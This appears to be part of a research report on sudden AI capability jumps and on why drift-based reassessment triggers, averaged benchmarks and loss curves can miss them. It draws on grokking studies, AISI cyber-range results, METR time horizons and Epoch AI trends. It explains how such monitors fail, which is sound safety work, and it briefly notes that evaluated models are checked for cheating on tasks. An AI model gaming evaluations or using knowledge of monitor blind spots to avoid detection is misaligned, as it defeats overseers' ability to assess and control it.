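Monitoring many skills would also produce many false alarms. Suppose a developer had a working precursor for each of 1,000 skills, and ten of those skills were about to jump. An alarm that caught all ten and had a false-alarm rate of 5% would also go off for about 50 of the other 990 skills, so only about one alarm in six would be real. That may be acceptable if checking each alarm takes an hour, but not if each one requires a full reassessment.

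Lead times measured in training steps are also hard to compare with the days or weeks that a reassessment takes. On a small network, 975 steps may take minutes. Even a short warning could be enough if the developer can pause the updates as soon as the monitor raises an alarm, and if the monitor checks the network more often than every few hundred steps. If learning continues while people decide what to do, the jump will probably happen before they finish.

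## How can a smooth average hide a sudden change?

Most of the grokking networks learned only one task, so a jump on that task was also a jump in the overall score. A large language model learns many thousands of things, and its developer usually sums them up in one number, such as the average loss on unseen text or the average score on a benchmark. That number can improve smoothly while individual skills appear abruptly. It can also barely change while a skill grows slowly, which is a separate problem for a drift-based trigger.

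### Many small steps

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed that a network's knowledge comes in small indivisible pieces, which they call quanta. A quantum might be a fact, or a rule for continuing a numbered list. In their model, a network has either learned a quantum or it hasn't. It learns the most widely useful ones first, and usefulness falls off as a power law. The $k$-th quantum in the order helps to predict a share of the training text proportional to

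$$p_k \propto k^{-(\alpha+1)},$$

where $\alpha$ is a positive constant. Suppose that each piece of text depends on just one quantum, and that the loss on it is $b$ before the network learns that quantum and $a$ afterwards. Once the network has learned the first $n$ quanta, its average loss is

$$L_n = a + (b-a)\sum_{k>n} p_k \approx a + A\,n^{-\alpha},$$

where $A$ is another constant. The sum covers the quanta that are still missing, each weighted by how often the text calls for it. The average loss therefore follows a smooth power law even though every improvement was a step. If all quanta take up the same number of parameters, $n$ grows in proportion to the size of the network, so the loss also follows a power law in size, as it does in practice.

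The steps are far too small to see. In this model, when a network has learned $n$ quanta, learning one more removes about $\alpha/n$ of its remaining removable loss. Michaud and colleagues measured an exponent $\alpha$ of 0.083 in Pythia, a family of openly published language models. At that value, a network with 1,000 quanta would reduce its removable loss by less than 0.01% if it learned another. To halve the removable loss, it would need about 4,200 times as many quanta.

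Michaud and colleagues tested the idea on 500 versions of the odd-or-even problem that Barak and colleagues used. Each input had 100 random bits and a label for the version, and the answer depended on three of the bits. The most common version made up about a third of the examples and the rarest about 0.006%. The loss on each version stayed flat for a while and then dropped. The drops came at different times, so the average loss fell smoothly. Rarer versions took longer to learn. A version ten times rarer took about 6.5 times as long, less than the ten times predicted by the simplest form of the theory.

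Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, measured how much averaging smooths the curve. Over 64 similar tasks, the fall in the average loss was 22.6 times as broad as the median task's own transition. They also added prerequisites to the theory. The time a network needs to learn a skill is proportional to

$$\frac{\kappa}{p},$$

where $p$ is how often the training data calls for the skill and $\kappa$ is how hard the skill is, given what the network already knows. Learning one skill can therefore bring another within reach without any change in the data.

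In one experiment by Minniti and colleagues, each of 32 tasks combined a part of its own with a part that all the tasks shared. When the network learned one task's own part, which is enough to settle the answer half the time, its loss on that task fell to half a bit. The loss stayed there until the network learned the shared part, and then collapsed. A tester who gave partial credit would have seen the halfway stage and had some warning. But the researchers also point out that a single jump on a task may come from learning several skills together, so the shape of one curve doesn't show how many skills the network learned.

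The quantization model may also explain why some benchmark scores jump and others climb gradually. A score will jump if the benchmark depends on one quantum, or on several that are close together in the learning order, and will rise gradually if the quanta are spread out. Michaud and colleagues suggest that developers could forecast an ability by estimating how often it would help to predict the training text. That might work for a fixed body of text, but a skill that is rare on the web may come up daily in a product that learns from its users. Under the theory, the model would then learn that skill much earlier.

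### Do language models learn in steps?

The artificial tasks had separate skills built into them, so it isn't surprising that the networks learned them separately. The evidence from ordinary text is more mixed. Michaud and colleagues measured the loss of Pythia models with 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters on about 10 million individual tokens. On some tokens the loss dropped at one model size, but on most it improved at several. This fits their theory if most tokens depend on many quanta. But they concede that it might be simpler to treat learning as gradual, and say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete. They also had only one training run at each size, so some of the sharp drops could be luck, as in Zhao and colleagues' experiments.

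Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, followed individual tokens through training itself, where measurements can be much closer together. They also compared models of different sizes and models trained on different amounts of text. In all, they used more than 110 training runs, with models of up to 6 billion parameters and up to 300 billion tokens of text. The loss on a typical token stayed level, fell over a limited stretch and levelled off again. They fitted each token's loss with an S-curve,

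$$\ell(t) \approx \ell_{\text{after}} + \Delta\,\bigl[1-\sigma(\lambda(t-\tau))\bigr],$$

where $\tau$ is the time at the middle of the fall, $\lambda$ is its sharpness, $\Delta$ is its size, and $\sigma$ is the standard S-shaped function. When Wang and colleagues lined up the curves by $\tau$, they had much the same shape. The tokens differed mainly in when the model learned them, with many learned early and fewer and fewer later on. The shared shape and the spread of learning times were enough to reproduce how fast the average loss fell. In separate runs with different random seeds, the same token's loss also dropped at about the same time.

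This is good evidence that the smooth average combines many changes at different times. It is weaker evidence that each change is sudden, because an S-curve can fit a fairly gradual decline as well as a steep one. Predicting one token is also a much smaller ability than one a safety tester would recognise. Sudden changes can also come from gradual ones. *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (2024) cites work by Okawa and colleagues in which smoothly improving skills multiply together to produce an ability that emerges suddenly, much like the ten-step attack.

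*Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) described it as still unclear how best to reconcile sudden abilities with smooth scaling laws. Later results narrow the possibilities, but a designer of triggers doesn't need to wait for a final answer. Skills that grow in steps, in S-curves or gradually can all produce the same smooth average, so an operator who sees one can't assume that the underlying skills are growing smoothly.

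### A jump large enough to see

One skill that does show up in a language model's average loss is induction, the copying of repeated sequences, which Howe later managed to predict. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) traced induction to attention heads that work in pairs. The earlier head, which Howe used as the warning sign, attaches information about the previous token to each token. A head in a later layer, the induction head, uses this information to find an earlier place where the current token appeared, and copies whatever came next. For example, the name "Dursley" appears repeatedly in the opening of a Harry Potter novel, and once a model has induction heads, it is much better at completing the name after the first few letters.

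Olsson and colleagues analysed 34 transformers, the largest with 13 billion parameters. They measured how much easier the 500th token of a text was to predict than the 50th, which shows how well a model uses earlier text. Early in training, this difference was below 0.15 nats. It rose to about 0.4 nats between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, then barely changed. Induction heads formed during the same period, which for a large model is perhaps 1% to 2% of training.

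The evidence that the heads caused the change is strong for small models. One-layer models can't form a pair of heads in different layers, and they never made the jump. When Olsson and colleagues altered the architecture so that one layer was enough, one-layer models made it too, and two-layer models made it sooner. Removing the heads from small models that used only attention removed almost all of the advantage. For the largest models, the evidence is only a correlation. Each was trained once, with about 15 saved copies, so two changes could easily seem to coincide.

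The jump left a visible bump in the average loss, the only place where the curve briefly steepened instead of flattening out. The bump was probably visible because ordinary text repeats itself so much that better copying helps with a large share of tokens. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) reports a larger effect in small networks trained on a labelling task that depends on induction. Their loss fell suddenly to nearly zero as the heads formed, because the average measured little besides induction.

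Most skills have far less weight in the average loss. Olsson and colleagues remark that the emergence of arithmetic "would be microscopic on the loss curve". Suppose a piece of technical knowledge matters for one token in a million, and learning it lowers the loss on those tokens by 5 nats, a huge improvement. The average loss then falls by 0.000005 nats. No operator would notice that, however sudden it was. A smooth loss curve is therefore evidence only that no very widely used skill has jumped.

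Changes can also cancel out. In the same Harry Potter passage, "Mrs Dursley" appears twice before "Mrs Potter" first appears. A model with induction heads predicts "Dursley" again after "Mrs", so its loss on "Potter" went up during the jump while its loss on most repeated words went down. The improvements were larger overall, so the average still improved. But a system could become much better at one thing and worse at several others, and the average might not change.

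### Splitting the loss apart

Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, looked for jumps hidden by the smooth average without deciding beforehand which skills to test. Their method, POLCA, records the loss on each example separately and groups the examples whose losses fall together. It also splits each example's loss according to how the network's weights moved, because the loss on an example that depends on several skills combines several falls, which grouping alone can't separate.

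A network with nine million weights can be treated as a point in a space with nine million dimensions, and training moves that point. The procedure starts by choosing directions in this space. At regular intervals, Kangaslahti and colleagues find the direction in which the average loss curves most sharply, excluding those already chosen. They expect such directions to matter for what the network learns. Some reflect only back-and-forth wobbling, so the researchers discard any along which the average loss rose over the whole run.

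They then calculate how much each direction contributed to the change in each example's loss. Let $\theta_t$ be the weights at one checkpoint and $\theta_{t+1}$ the weights at the next. For an example $x$ and a direction $b$, the contribution is approximately

$$\langle b, \nabla L(x;\theta_t)\rangle\,\langle b, \theta_{t+1}-\theta_t\rangle.$$

The first factor is the slope of the example's loss in that direction, and the second is how far the weights moved along it. A further term corrects for curvature. Summing the contributions over training gives one curve for each pair of example and direction.

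Finally, for each direction, a clustering program groups the examples whose curves have a similar shape and timing. The researchers then check what the examples in each group have in common. An example can belong to different groups in different directions, so the method can detect several skills behind a single answer.

POLCA was tested on a small transformer that learned to add three-digit numbers. One skill it was meant to recover was carrying, as when 7 + 5 puts an extra 1 in the next column. The table compares POLCA with two simpler methods, one that groups examples by their ordinary loss and one that splits the loss by individual weights.

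| Method | Largest share of carries in any group | Groups with a late breakthrough |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 51.4% | 0% |
| Loss split by individual weights | 79.2% | 1.9% |
| POLCA | 97.3% | 35.5% |

Grouping by ordinary loss separated predictions by their digit position in the answer, but not by whether they involved a carry. The 51.4% share of carries is close to chance, since nearly half of random sums carry into the tens or hundreds column. POLCA produced a group that was almost entirely carries. It also produced recognisable groups for a 40-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, such as places where "to" or "from" follows the first clause of a sentence.

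In the last column, Kangaslahti and colleagues count a breakthrough as late if a group's curves bend most sharply after step 1,000, when the average loss had flattened out. Every curve bends most sharply somewhere, so the 35.5% shows when changes happened but not how steep they were. The figure is still informative, because only 3.1% of groups qualified when the directions were chosen at random.

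A breakthrough in one direction also does not necessarily make the model suddenly more capable. The ordinary loss on the same examples often stayed smooth because other directions contributed at other times, so a person using the model would not have noticed a sudden change. These results are therefore better evidence of how networks learn than of how often their abilities jump.

POLCA would be hard to use as an alarm. It takes its directions from checkpoints throughout the run, so it explains a run after it has finished. It also needs frequent checkpoints, every 20 steps or less in the addition experiment, and the curvature calculations take a lot of computation for large models. The researchers think directions that take less computation to find might work nearly as well, but they have tested this only on the addition task.

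### How an average dilutes a skill

A benchmark score can hide a new skill simply because it averages many tasks. Suppose an operator monitors the average success rate on 1,000 equally weighted tasks, one of which measures a dangerous skill. If the system goes from never solving that task to always solving it, the average rises by only 0.1 percentage points.

Now suppose that the average is 70% and the system makes one independent attempt at each task. The standard error of the average is

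$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7\times 0.3}{1000}} \approx 0.014,$$

or about 1.4 points, fourteen times the effect of the new skill. For the difference between two such measurements it is about 2 points. An operator who wants few false alarms might permit a drift of 4 points, and then forty tasks could go from never solved to always solved without setting off the trigger.

Rerunning the same tasks reduces the error, because many of them will give the same result every time. If the system always solves 650 of the tasks, never solves 250, and solves the remaining 100 half the time, the average is still 70%, but the standard error of the difference between two runs falls to about 0.7 points. That is still seven times the 0.1-point change the operator needs to detect. To bring the error down to 0.05 points, so that such a change would stand out, the operator would have to run the whole benchmark about 200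 times before the change and 200 times after it.

Comparing results task by task takes far fewer attempts than comparing averages. With five attempts at each task before the change and five after, the new skill shows up as a task that went from no successes to five. An unreliable task could do the same by luck, but the chance is only about 1 in 1,000 for each one, or about 1 in 10 that at least one of the 100 does. Ten runs of the benchmark are enough to find a change that would take 400 runs to see in the average, because adding up the results hides which tasks changed.

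As with the *RADE* statistic, the speed of the change makes no difference. If the system took a year to learn the dangerous task, the average would still rise by only 0.1 points. The problem is that $K$, in the notation used for lead time, is large. It is 1,000 here even if no other task gets worse. To catch a rise from zero to a danger threshold of 50% success, the permitted drift would have to be below 0.05 points.

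Agents that learn on the job show the same effect. *EdgeBench* (2026), a benchmark from ByteDance's research group Seed, gave five models 134 long tasks in areas such as software engineering, science and games. Each model had three 12-hour runs at each task, with feedback as it worked. On single tasks the scores rose smoothly in some cases, and in others they went through long plateaus, sudden breakthroughs or setbacks. The average over all the tasks followed

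$$S(t) = \frac{S_{\max}}{1+(t_{\text{mid}}/t)^{\beta}}$$

very closely, where $t$ is working time, $S_{\max}$ is the ceiling, $t_{\text{mid}}$ is the time taken to reach half of it, and $\beta$ sets the steepness. The fit improved steadily as the researchers averaged over more tasks.

They could forecast the average for the rest of the 12 hours from the first 6.5, with a typical error below one point out of 100. That accuracy is useful for planning around general progress, but the forecast could still miss a complete jump on any one task, because a single task that goes from 0 to 100 moves the average of 134 tasks by only 0.75 points.

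### What targeted probes recover

The most direct way to avoid dilution is to use a targeted probe, a small test of only tasks that need one skill. If the system goes from solving none of these tasks to solving all of them, its score on the probe rises by 100 points.

A probe is most useful when the skill grows slowly. Suppose success on the dangerous tasks rises steadily from 0% to 100% over a year, the danger threshold is 50%, and the permitted drift on the probe is 20 points. The trigger fires after about ten weeks, which leaves nearly sixteen weeks for reassessment and safeguards before the threshold is reached. The probe still needs enough tasks to measure the drift precisely. With 20 tasks and one attempt at each, the standard error at a 20% success rate is about 9 points, so the trigger could easily fire several weeks early or late.

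If the skill jumps between two measurements, the probe detects a crossing that would otherwise be missed, but only after it has happened.

A probe is also an average, though over fewer skills. In the addition experiment, scoring each digit separately would still have mixed sums that carry with sums that don't. A "chemistry" probe may likewise combine dozens of skills, so a jump in the one that matters could raise the probe's score by only a few points.

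Nobody can design a probe for a skill they haven't thought of. Comparing a broad set of tasks one by one can help, because it shows which tasks have changed without anyone naming the skill first. Kangaslahti and colleagues' groups have the same advantage. But at least one task in the set has to depend on the new skill. Otherwise, the results on all 1,000 tasks can stay the same while the system learns it.

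## Have dangerous capabilities risen suddenly in practice?

Most of the training experiments used small networks and harmless skills. Since 2023, government institutes, research groups and developers have tested frontier models (the most capable of their time) for skills that could do real harm, and now have enough results to plot trends. The data are good for hacking, fairly good for long stretches of autonomous work, and poor for biology.

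A graph of these results can seem to jump even when the underlying trend hasn't changed. If a capability doubles every few months, its curve looks nearly vertical on a linear scale, even though the growth rate is constant. If developers improve their models steadily but outsiders see them only on release, the improvement appears as a series of steps. The trend breaks only if the growth rate changes or the whole curve shifts upwards. A trigger's designer can allow for steep growth by setting a tighter limit, and for release-day steps by testing each model before release, but can't calculate an allowance for a break that hasn't happened yet.

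### Hacking

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has evaluated frontier models since November 2023. According to its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models could by then complete apprentice-level cyber tasks half the time on average, up from just over 10% in early 2024.

A pass rate can't rise above 100%, so AISI also estimates each model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long a human expert would need. AISI timed experts on over a third of its tasks and used estimates for the rest. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. Each attempt could use at most 2.5 million tokens. This limit keeps models comparable over time but understates what they can do with more tokens.

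In November 2025, AISI estimated that the time horizon of the best models was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, measured from late 2024. Leaving out any single model gave estimates between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so the trend didn't depend on one unusual result. AISI then tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and both performed well above either trend. AISI doesn't know whether these results are an isolated break or the start of a faster trend.

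The size of the break is also unknown, because the models had nearly reached the test suite's ceiling. Only six tasks in the suite take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview solved all six every time. GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, and the sixth as well after AISI removed the token limit. A ceiling is a problem for triggers even without a sudden jump, because once a metric reaches it, the measured drift stays near zero however much more capable the system becomes.

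Some evidence of the change comes from outside the test suite. *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reported in July that disclosures of software vulnerabilities spiked after Mythos. Disclosures also depend on how many people are looking for vulnerabilities, so the spike doesn't measure capability directly.

Anthropic's own tests show further gains since then. In September, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 substantially outperformed Claude Opus 5, a model from July, on almost all the cyber tests in its system card (the document in which a developer describes a model's safety tests). Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, reports that the model matched or beat Mythos 5.1 on every cyber test it covers. These comparisons don't place the models on AISI's scale, so they can't settle whether the spring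 results began a new trend.

### Did partial scores rise before full attacks succeeded?

AISI also runs cyber ranges, simulated networks in which a model has to carry out a long attack from start to finish. In one range, "The Last Ones", the model must complete 32 steps across a corporate network of about 20 computers. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. The network has no active defenders, and the model starts with a foothold inside it.

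On one multi-step cyber attack, partial scores rose before any model finished. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. The average number of completed steps rose from 1.7 to 9.8 over that period, and the best single run reached step 22, short of finishing. Within months, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had each finished the attack in 3 out of 10 attempts. A later checkpoint of Mythos Preview finished it in 6 out of 10. That checkpoint also completed "Cooling Tower", an attack on an industrial control system that no model had completed before, in 3 out of 10 attempts.

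Anyone tracking how many steps models completed would therefore have known that they were getting closer to finishing, but predicting when they would finish was much harder. The average had risen by about 0.45 steps a month, and at that rate it would have taken another four years to reach 32. If it had kept doubling at its earlier pace, it would have taken a year. Neither estimate would have helped much, because some runs can finish long before the average run does.

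A better method is to work out how reliable the model is at each step. Suppose that all 32 steps are equally hard, that the model completes each with probability $s$, and that a run ends at the first failure. The average number of completed steps is then

$$\sum_{i=1}^{32} s^i = \frac{s\,(1-s^{32})}{1-s},$$

and the chance of finishing is $s^{32}$. The table applies this to the published results.

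| Result on the 32-step range | Implied failure rate per step | Implied chance of finishing |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 steps on average (August 2024) | 37% | below 1 in a million |
| 9.8 steps on average (February 2026) | 8.8% | 5% |
| 3 of 10 runs finished (Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5) | 3.7% | 30% |
| 6 of 10 runs finished (later Mythos Preview) | 1.6% | 60% |

By this estimate, the February model already had about a 5% chance of finishing, and ten runs would more likely than not have produced no completions. To reach six completions in ten, the failure rate had to halve a little more than twice. Much of the apparent jump in completions could therefore come from pass-or-fail scoring of a long task, as Schaeffer and colleagues argued for arithmetic.

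The estimate is rough because real steps differ in difficulty. Models also do better with more tokens, with no sign of levelling off. If the later tests allowed more tokens than the tests behind the earlier averages, the larger budget could explain much of the last improvement. To compare failure rates over time, an operator has to keep the token budget fixed, and test separately with the largest budget a real attacker could afford.

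The two versions of Mythos Preview are a rare case in which outsiders tested the same model at different points in its development. AISI concludes that notable capability jumps can happen without a new model release. The difference between 3 and 6 successes in ten is weak evidence on its own, because two equally good versions would produce a gap at least that large in the same direction nearly one time in five. The completion of the second range makes AISI's conclusion more convincing. If there was a jump, it happened during training, so a rule that requires new tests only when the model's name changes could miss it.

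AISI's range results also show how long other developers take to catch up. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, got as far through the 32 steps as Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released less than seven months earlier. The leading models' results can give the developer of such a model several months' warning of what its next release may be able to do.

### Autonomous work

METR, a research non-profit, tests AI models on software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks of different lengths. For each model, it fits a curve relating the chance of success to task length. The model's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%, or 80% for a stricter measure. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the 50% horizon doubled every 196.5 days over the whole record and every 130.8 days from 2023 onwards.

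METR's previous set of tasks gave a doubling time of 165.3 days since 2023, with a range of 129 to 211 days. The new figure is a fifth shorter, which is still within that range. It fell mostly because METR enlarged the task set and re-estimated the horizons, and an operator could easily mistake such a revision for faster progress.

According to Globaia, METR's time horizon grew from 2 seconds in 2019 to roughly 17 hours in April 2026, or about 15 doublings. On a linear scale, the last doubling accounts for half of the total rise, so the graph seems to shoot up at the end no matter when it ends. Steep growth that accelerated somewhat explains most of this record without a sudden jump.

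AISI analysed METR's 80% horizons and found that they had doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024. Adding Mythos Preview, the model that broke AISI's hacking trend, shortened the doubling time only to 4 months, so it made little difference to this broader measure of software work. However, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, which weakens this comparison too.

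METR's published record had no horizon for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Grok 4.3 in May 2026. One evaluation takes at least one to two weeks and includes about 1,000 runs, which people partly check by hand for cheating. The horizon also doesn't show how uneven a model's performance is. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A small rise in the horizon could therefore mean that a model became slightly more reliable at everything, or that it completely mastered a few tasks it used to fail.

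### Release-day steps and a real break

Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The highest score on the index rises in steps as new models are released. GPT-4 scored 126.2 in March 2023, and no model scored higher until Claude 3 Opus reached 126.5 almost a year later.

The steps look larger when you follow only one company. Epoch AI gives Claude Opus 4.8, released on 28 May 2026, a score of 157.7, and Claude Fable 5, released twelve days later, 162.5. That difference equals about four months of progress at the current rate, but the time between releases doesn't show how quickly Anthropic made that progress. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro had already scored 161.7 in April, so the industry's record rose by less than one point. Similarly, The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* contrasts Fable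 5's 88% on the benchmark's hardest tier with less than 10% for Opus 4.5, but GPT-5.5 scored 75%.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether release dates could also explain a general speed-up. The researchers drew straight lines between record-setting models so that frequent releases wouldn't look like faster progress. They then fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier part of each series and checked how well each curve predicted the rest.

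The speed-up still appeared in three of four measures: the index, METR's horizon and a combined mathematics score. Two separate lines fit the data best, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. Developers began using much more reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and more computation per answer at about the same time, so Epoch AI can't attribute the break to any one of these changes.

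The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no speed-up. It gives a model only five attempts at writing working code and no outside tools. It also had only about a year of earlier data, which made a change harder to detect. Epoch AI suggests that progress may have accelerated most where a computer can check the answer automatically, since that makes reinforcement learning easier. This is true of many hacking tasks but mostly not of laboratory work in biology, so a sudden acceleration in one need not appear in the other.

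In an update with data to September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the index grew by 6 points a year before reasoning models and 14 points a year afterwards. On 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning model, the new trend line was already 4.7 points above the old one, or about nine months of progress at the old rate.

Even so, the break would have been hard to recognise when it happened. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 136.6, within the old trend's 90% confidence range for the next record, which went up to 137.7. The first score clearly above the range came three months later, when o1 scored 142.7 against a limit of 139.2. Epoch AI calculated these limits afterwards, so someone watching at the time might have needed even longer to recognise the break. Epoch AI's earlier analysis, *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, dated the acceleration to April 2024 for the index and October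 for METR's horizon.

Since the break, progress on the index has been remarkably steady:

| Record-setting model | Released | Score | Trend line on that date |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 | 137.3 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 141.0 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 150.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 153.1 | 154.1 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 158.6 | 158.2 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 160.1 |
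| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 162.0 |

The models fall close to the line partly because Epoch AI fitted it to them. The standard version of GPT-5.5 scored 158.7, slightly below the line, but far exceeded AISI's trend for cyber tasks. An operator who monitored the general index would have had no reason to expect that. This is an example of the dilution problem from the previous section, involving a frontier model and a dangerous skill.

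A new break would also take time to show up in the index. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, the trend line stood at about 168, and the 90% range for a new record extended to about 174. A model could therefore be five months ahead of the trend and still fall within that range.

### Biology and AI research

For biology, developers mostly publish judgements about whether a model has passed a threshold. Anthropic's CB-1 category covers models that can help with known chemical or biological weapons, and CB-2 covers those that can help with new ones. In September, Anthropic put Opus 5.5 in CB-1 but not CB-2. The model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 in tests of these capabilities, so there is no sign of a sudden rise between the two.

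These categories can't show a growth rate, and a model could improve for a year without changing category. Opus 5.5 was judged to be below CB-2 partly because it hadn't improved on several weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying in Mythos 5.1. Fixing those weaknesses, like fixing the one weak step in the ten-step attack, could take a model over the threshold with little early warning, because its average score on biology tests might hardly move.

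In November, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced improvements in coding, reasoning and vision. Both names refer to the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards for biology and cybersecurity, and organisations must apply for access to Mythos.

In AI research, the choice of models can make a threshold appear to have been crossed. The Opus 5.5 system card reports no sustained doubling of Anthropic's pace of development that the company could attribute to AI. Globaia reports that METR's 5 November assessment, which covered Anthropic in October, found that progress there had about doubled. The two documents are six weeks apart, but AI's contribution did not necessarily leap in that time. METR and Anthropic used different standards, and Globaia explains that METR's figure for the benchmark trend was higher mainly because it included newer, unreleased models.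 Outsiders see a jump when a company gives them access, even if the change inside was gradual.

Whether a model is on trend also depends on where the trend begins. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on the September system card, notes that Mythos 5.1 was right on the "Mythos-era trend" of Anthropic's own version of the capabilities index. A model can be on trend because progress has been steady, or because the trend starts after the last sudden change. If a reassessment rule compares each model with a recently fitted trend line, it will soon treat a faster pace as normal.

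### How the forecasts fared

Forecasters can badly misjudge how fast a capability is growing even without a sudden jump. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions, including his own. He found that superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events) and the public underestimated progress most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it.

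Other forecasts overestimated the pace of progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their own scenario of very fast progress and found that measured progress was about 65% of the predicted pace. They later raised this estimate to about 75%. The table shows some of the predictions behind these verdicts.

| Prediction | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
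| FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark (Todd) | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark (Todd) | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon (most forecasters) | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | reached in April 2026 |
| SWE-bench Verified, a software benchmark (Lifland and Kokotajlo) | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |

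Todd, who had been more optimistic than most, expected FrontierMath to reach 97% only in 2030, so progress was more than three years ahead of his forecast. His forecast that METR's 80% horizon would reach 6 hours by the end of 2026 seems to be on track. Another forecaster, in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, had guessed that the 50% horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026, with a one-in-five chance of less than about 15 hours. In February, METR already estimated Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at about 12 hours.

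The largest error concerned research mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median estimate of about 2054 for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI published an AI solution to one of these in September 2026. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027. He says he expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and producing genuinely new ideas, so a good forecast of benchmark scores would not have been enough to predict this result.

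Todd gives two reasons for his other misses. Early in 2025 it was unclear whether the faster pace would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also hadn't fully appreciated that when progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is equivalent to a rise from 10% to 20%, rather than from 10% to 12%. Neither mistake involves a capability that appeared without warning. Someone who had extended Epoch AI's old trend line would have expected Fable 5's score in about May 2029, nearly three years after the model reached it.

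Such an error can harm a safety margin as much as a jump can. If developers believe that a capability doubles every 8 months, but it doubles every 4.7, a margin meant to last a year runs out after seven months. Suppose an operator raises the alarm when a model's time horizon is one doubling below the danger threshold, reassessment takes two weeks, and new safeguards then take six months. At 8 months per doubling, the safeguards are ready in time. At 4.7, the system crosses the threshold almost two months before they are ready, even though the capability grew smoothly and the alarm went off at the intended point.

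Frequent measurement helps with this kind of error because the operator can update the estimated slope and move the alarm further below the threshold. AISI revised its doubling time within three months, but two models then exceeded the revised trend. The margin between the alarm and the threshold therefore has to cover errors in the slope as well as the time needed to respond.

These series compare successive models rather than follow one deployed system as it learns. Each new model brings more computation, new training methods or better data. A coding assistant that learns from its users gets none of these from experience alone, so the 4.7-month doubling time is not a valid estimate of its growth rate $v$. The figures do apply when an operator replaces the model underneath a system but keeps its notes and stored skills. The system then gets a generation's improvement in a day, and drift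 measured with the old model no longer indicates how far the system is from the danger threshold.

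## Can a system that learns after release jump?

When an operator replaces the model underneath a product, the operator knows the date and can test the result, but learning from use has no such date. Evidence about sudden jumps from this kind of learning is thin and mostly indirect, and none of it documents a deployed system that abruptly became dangerous. Cursor's account of its Composer model reports no sudden gain in a dangerous capability, but this is only weak reassurance because Cursor tests its updates for lost abilities, not new ones. The closest experiments took place in laboratories, on harmless tasks.

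### A jump during reinforcement learning

Composer's weights change through reinforcement learning. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) found a jump much like grokking in this kind of training. They wrote families of programming problems based on Manufactoria, a 2010 Flash game about sorting robots. Each robot carries a strip of coloured tape, and the model has to write a program from two kinds of component. One removes the colour at the front of the tape and routes the robot based on that colour, and the other adds a colour at the end. Sun and colleagues invented the programming language, so the model can't have seen solutions in its training text.

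The main experiment used a family of problems called HAS, in which a program must accept only tapes that contain a particular sequence of colours. Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a model with 4 billion parameters, solved none of the 100 test problems in 128 attempts at each. Those 12,800 failures are still consistent with a success rate of about 1 in 4,300.

Ordinary reinforcement learning made no progress. It compares several attempts at the same problem and reinforces the better ones, so the model learns nothing when every attempt scores zero. Sun and colleagues therefore started by giving partial credit for the share of test cases a program passed, then switched to rewarding only programs that passed every test. For about 450 training steps after the switch, fewer than 1% of the programs were completely correct. The success rate then rose abruptly, and the finished model solved nearly every problem.

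A thousand steps took about three days on 16 Nvidia H100 processors, so the plateau lasted roughly 32 hours. One of METR's evaluations takes far longer than that, so even an alarm on the first day would have helped only if the developer had paused training.

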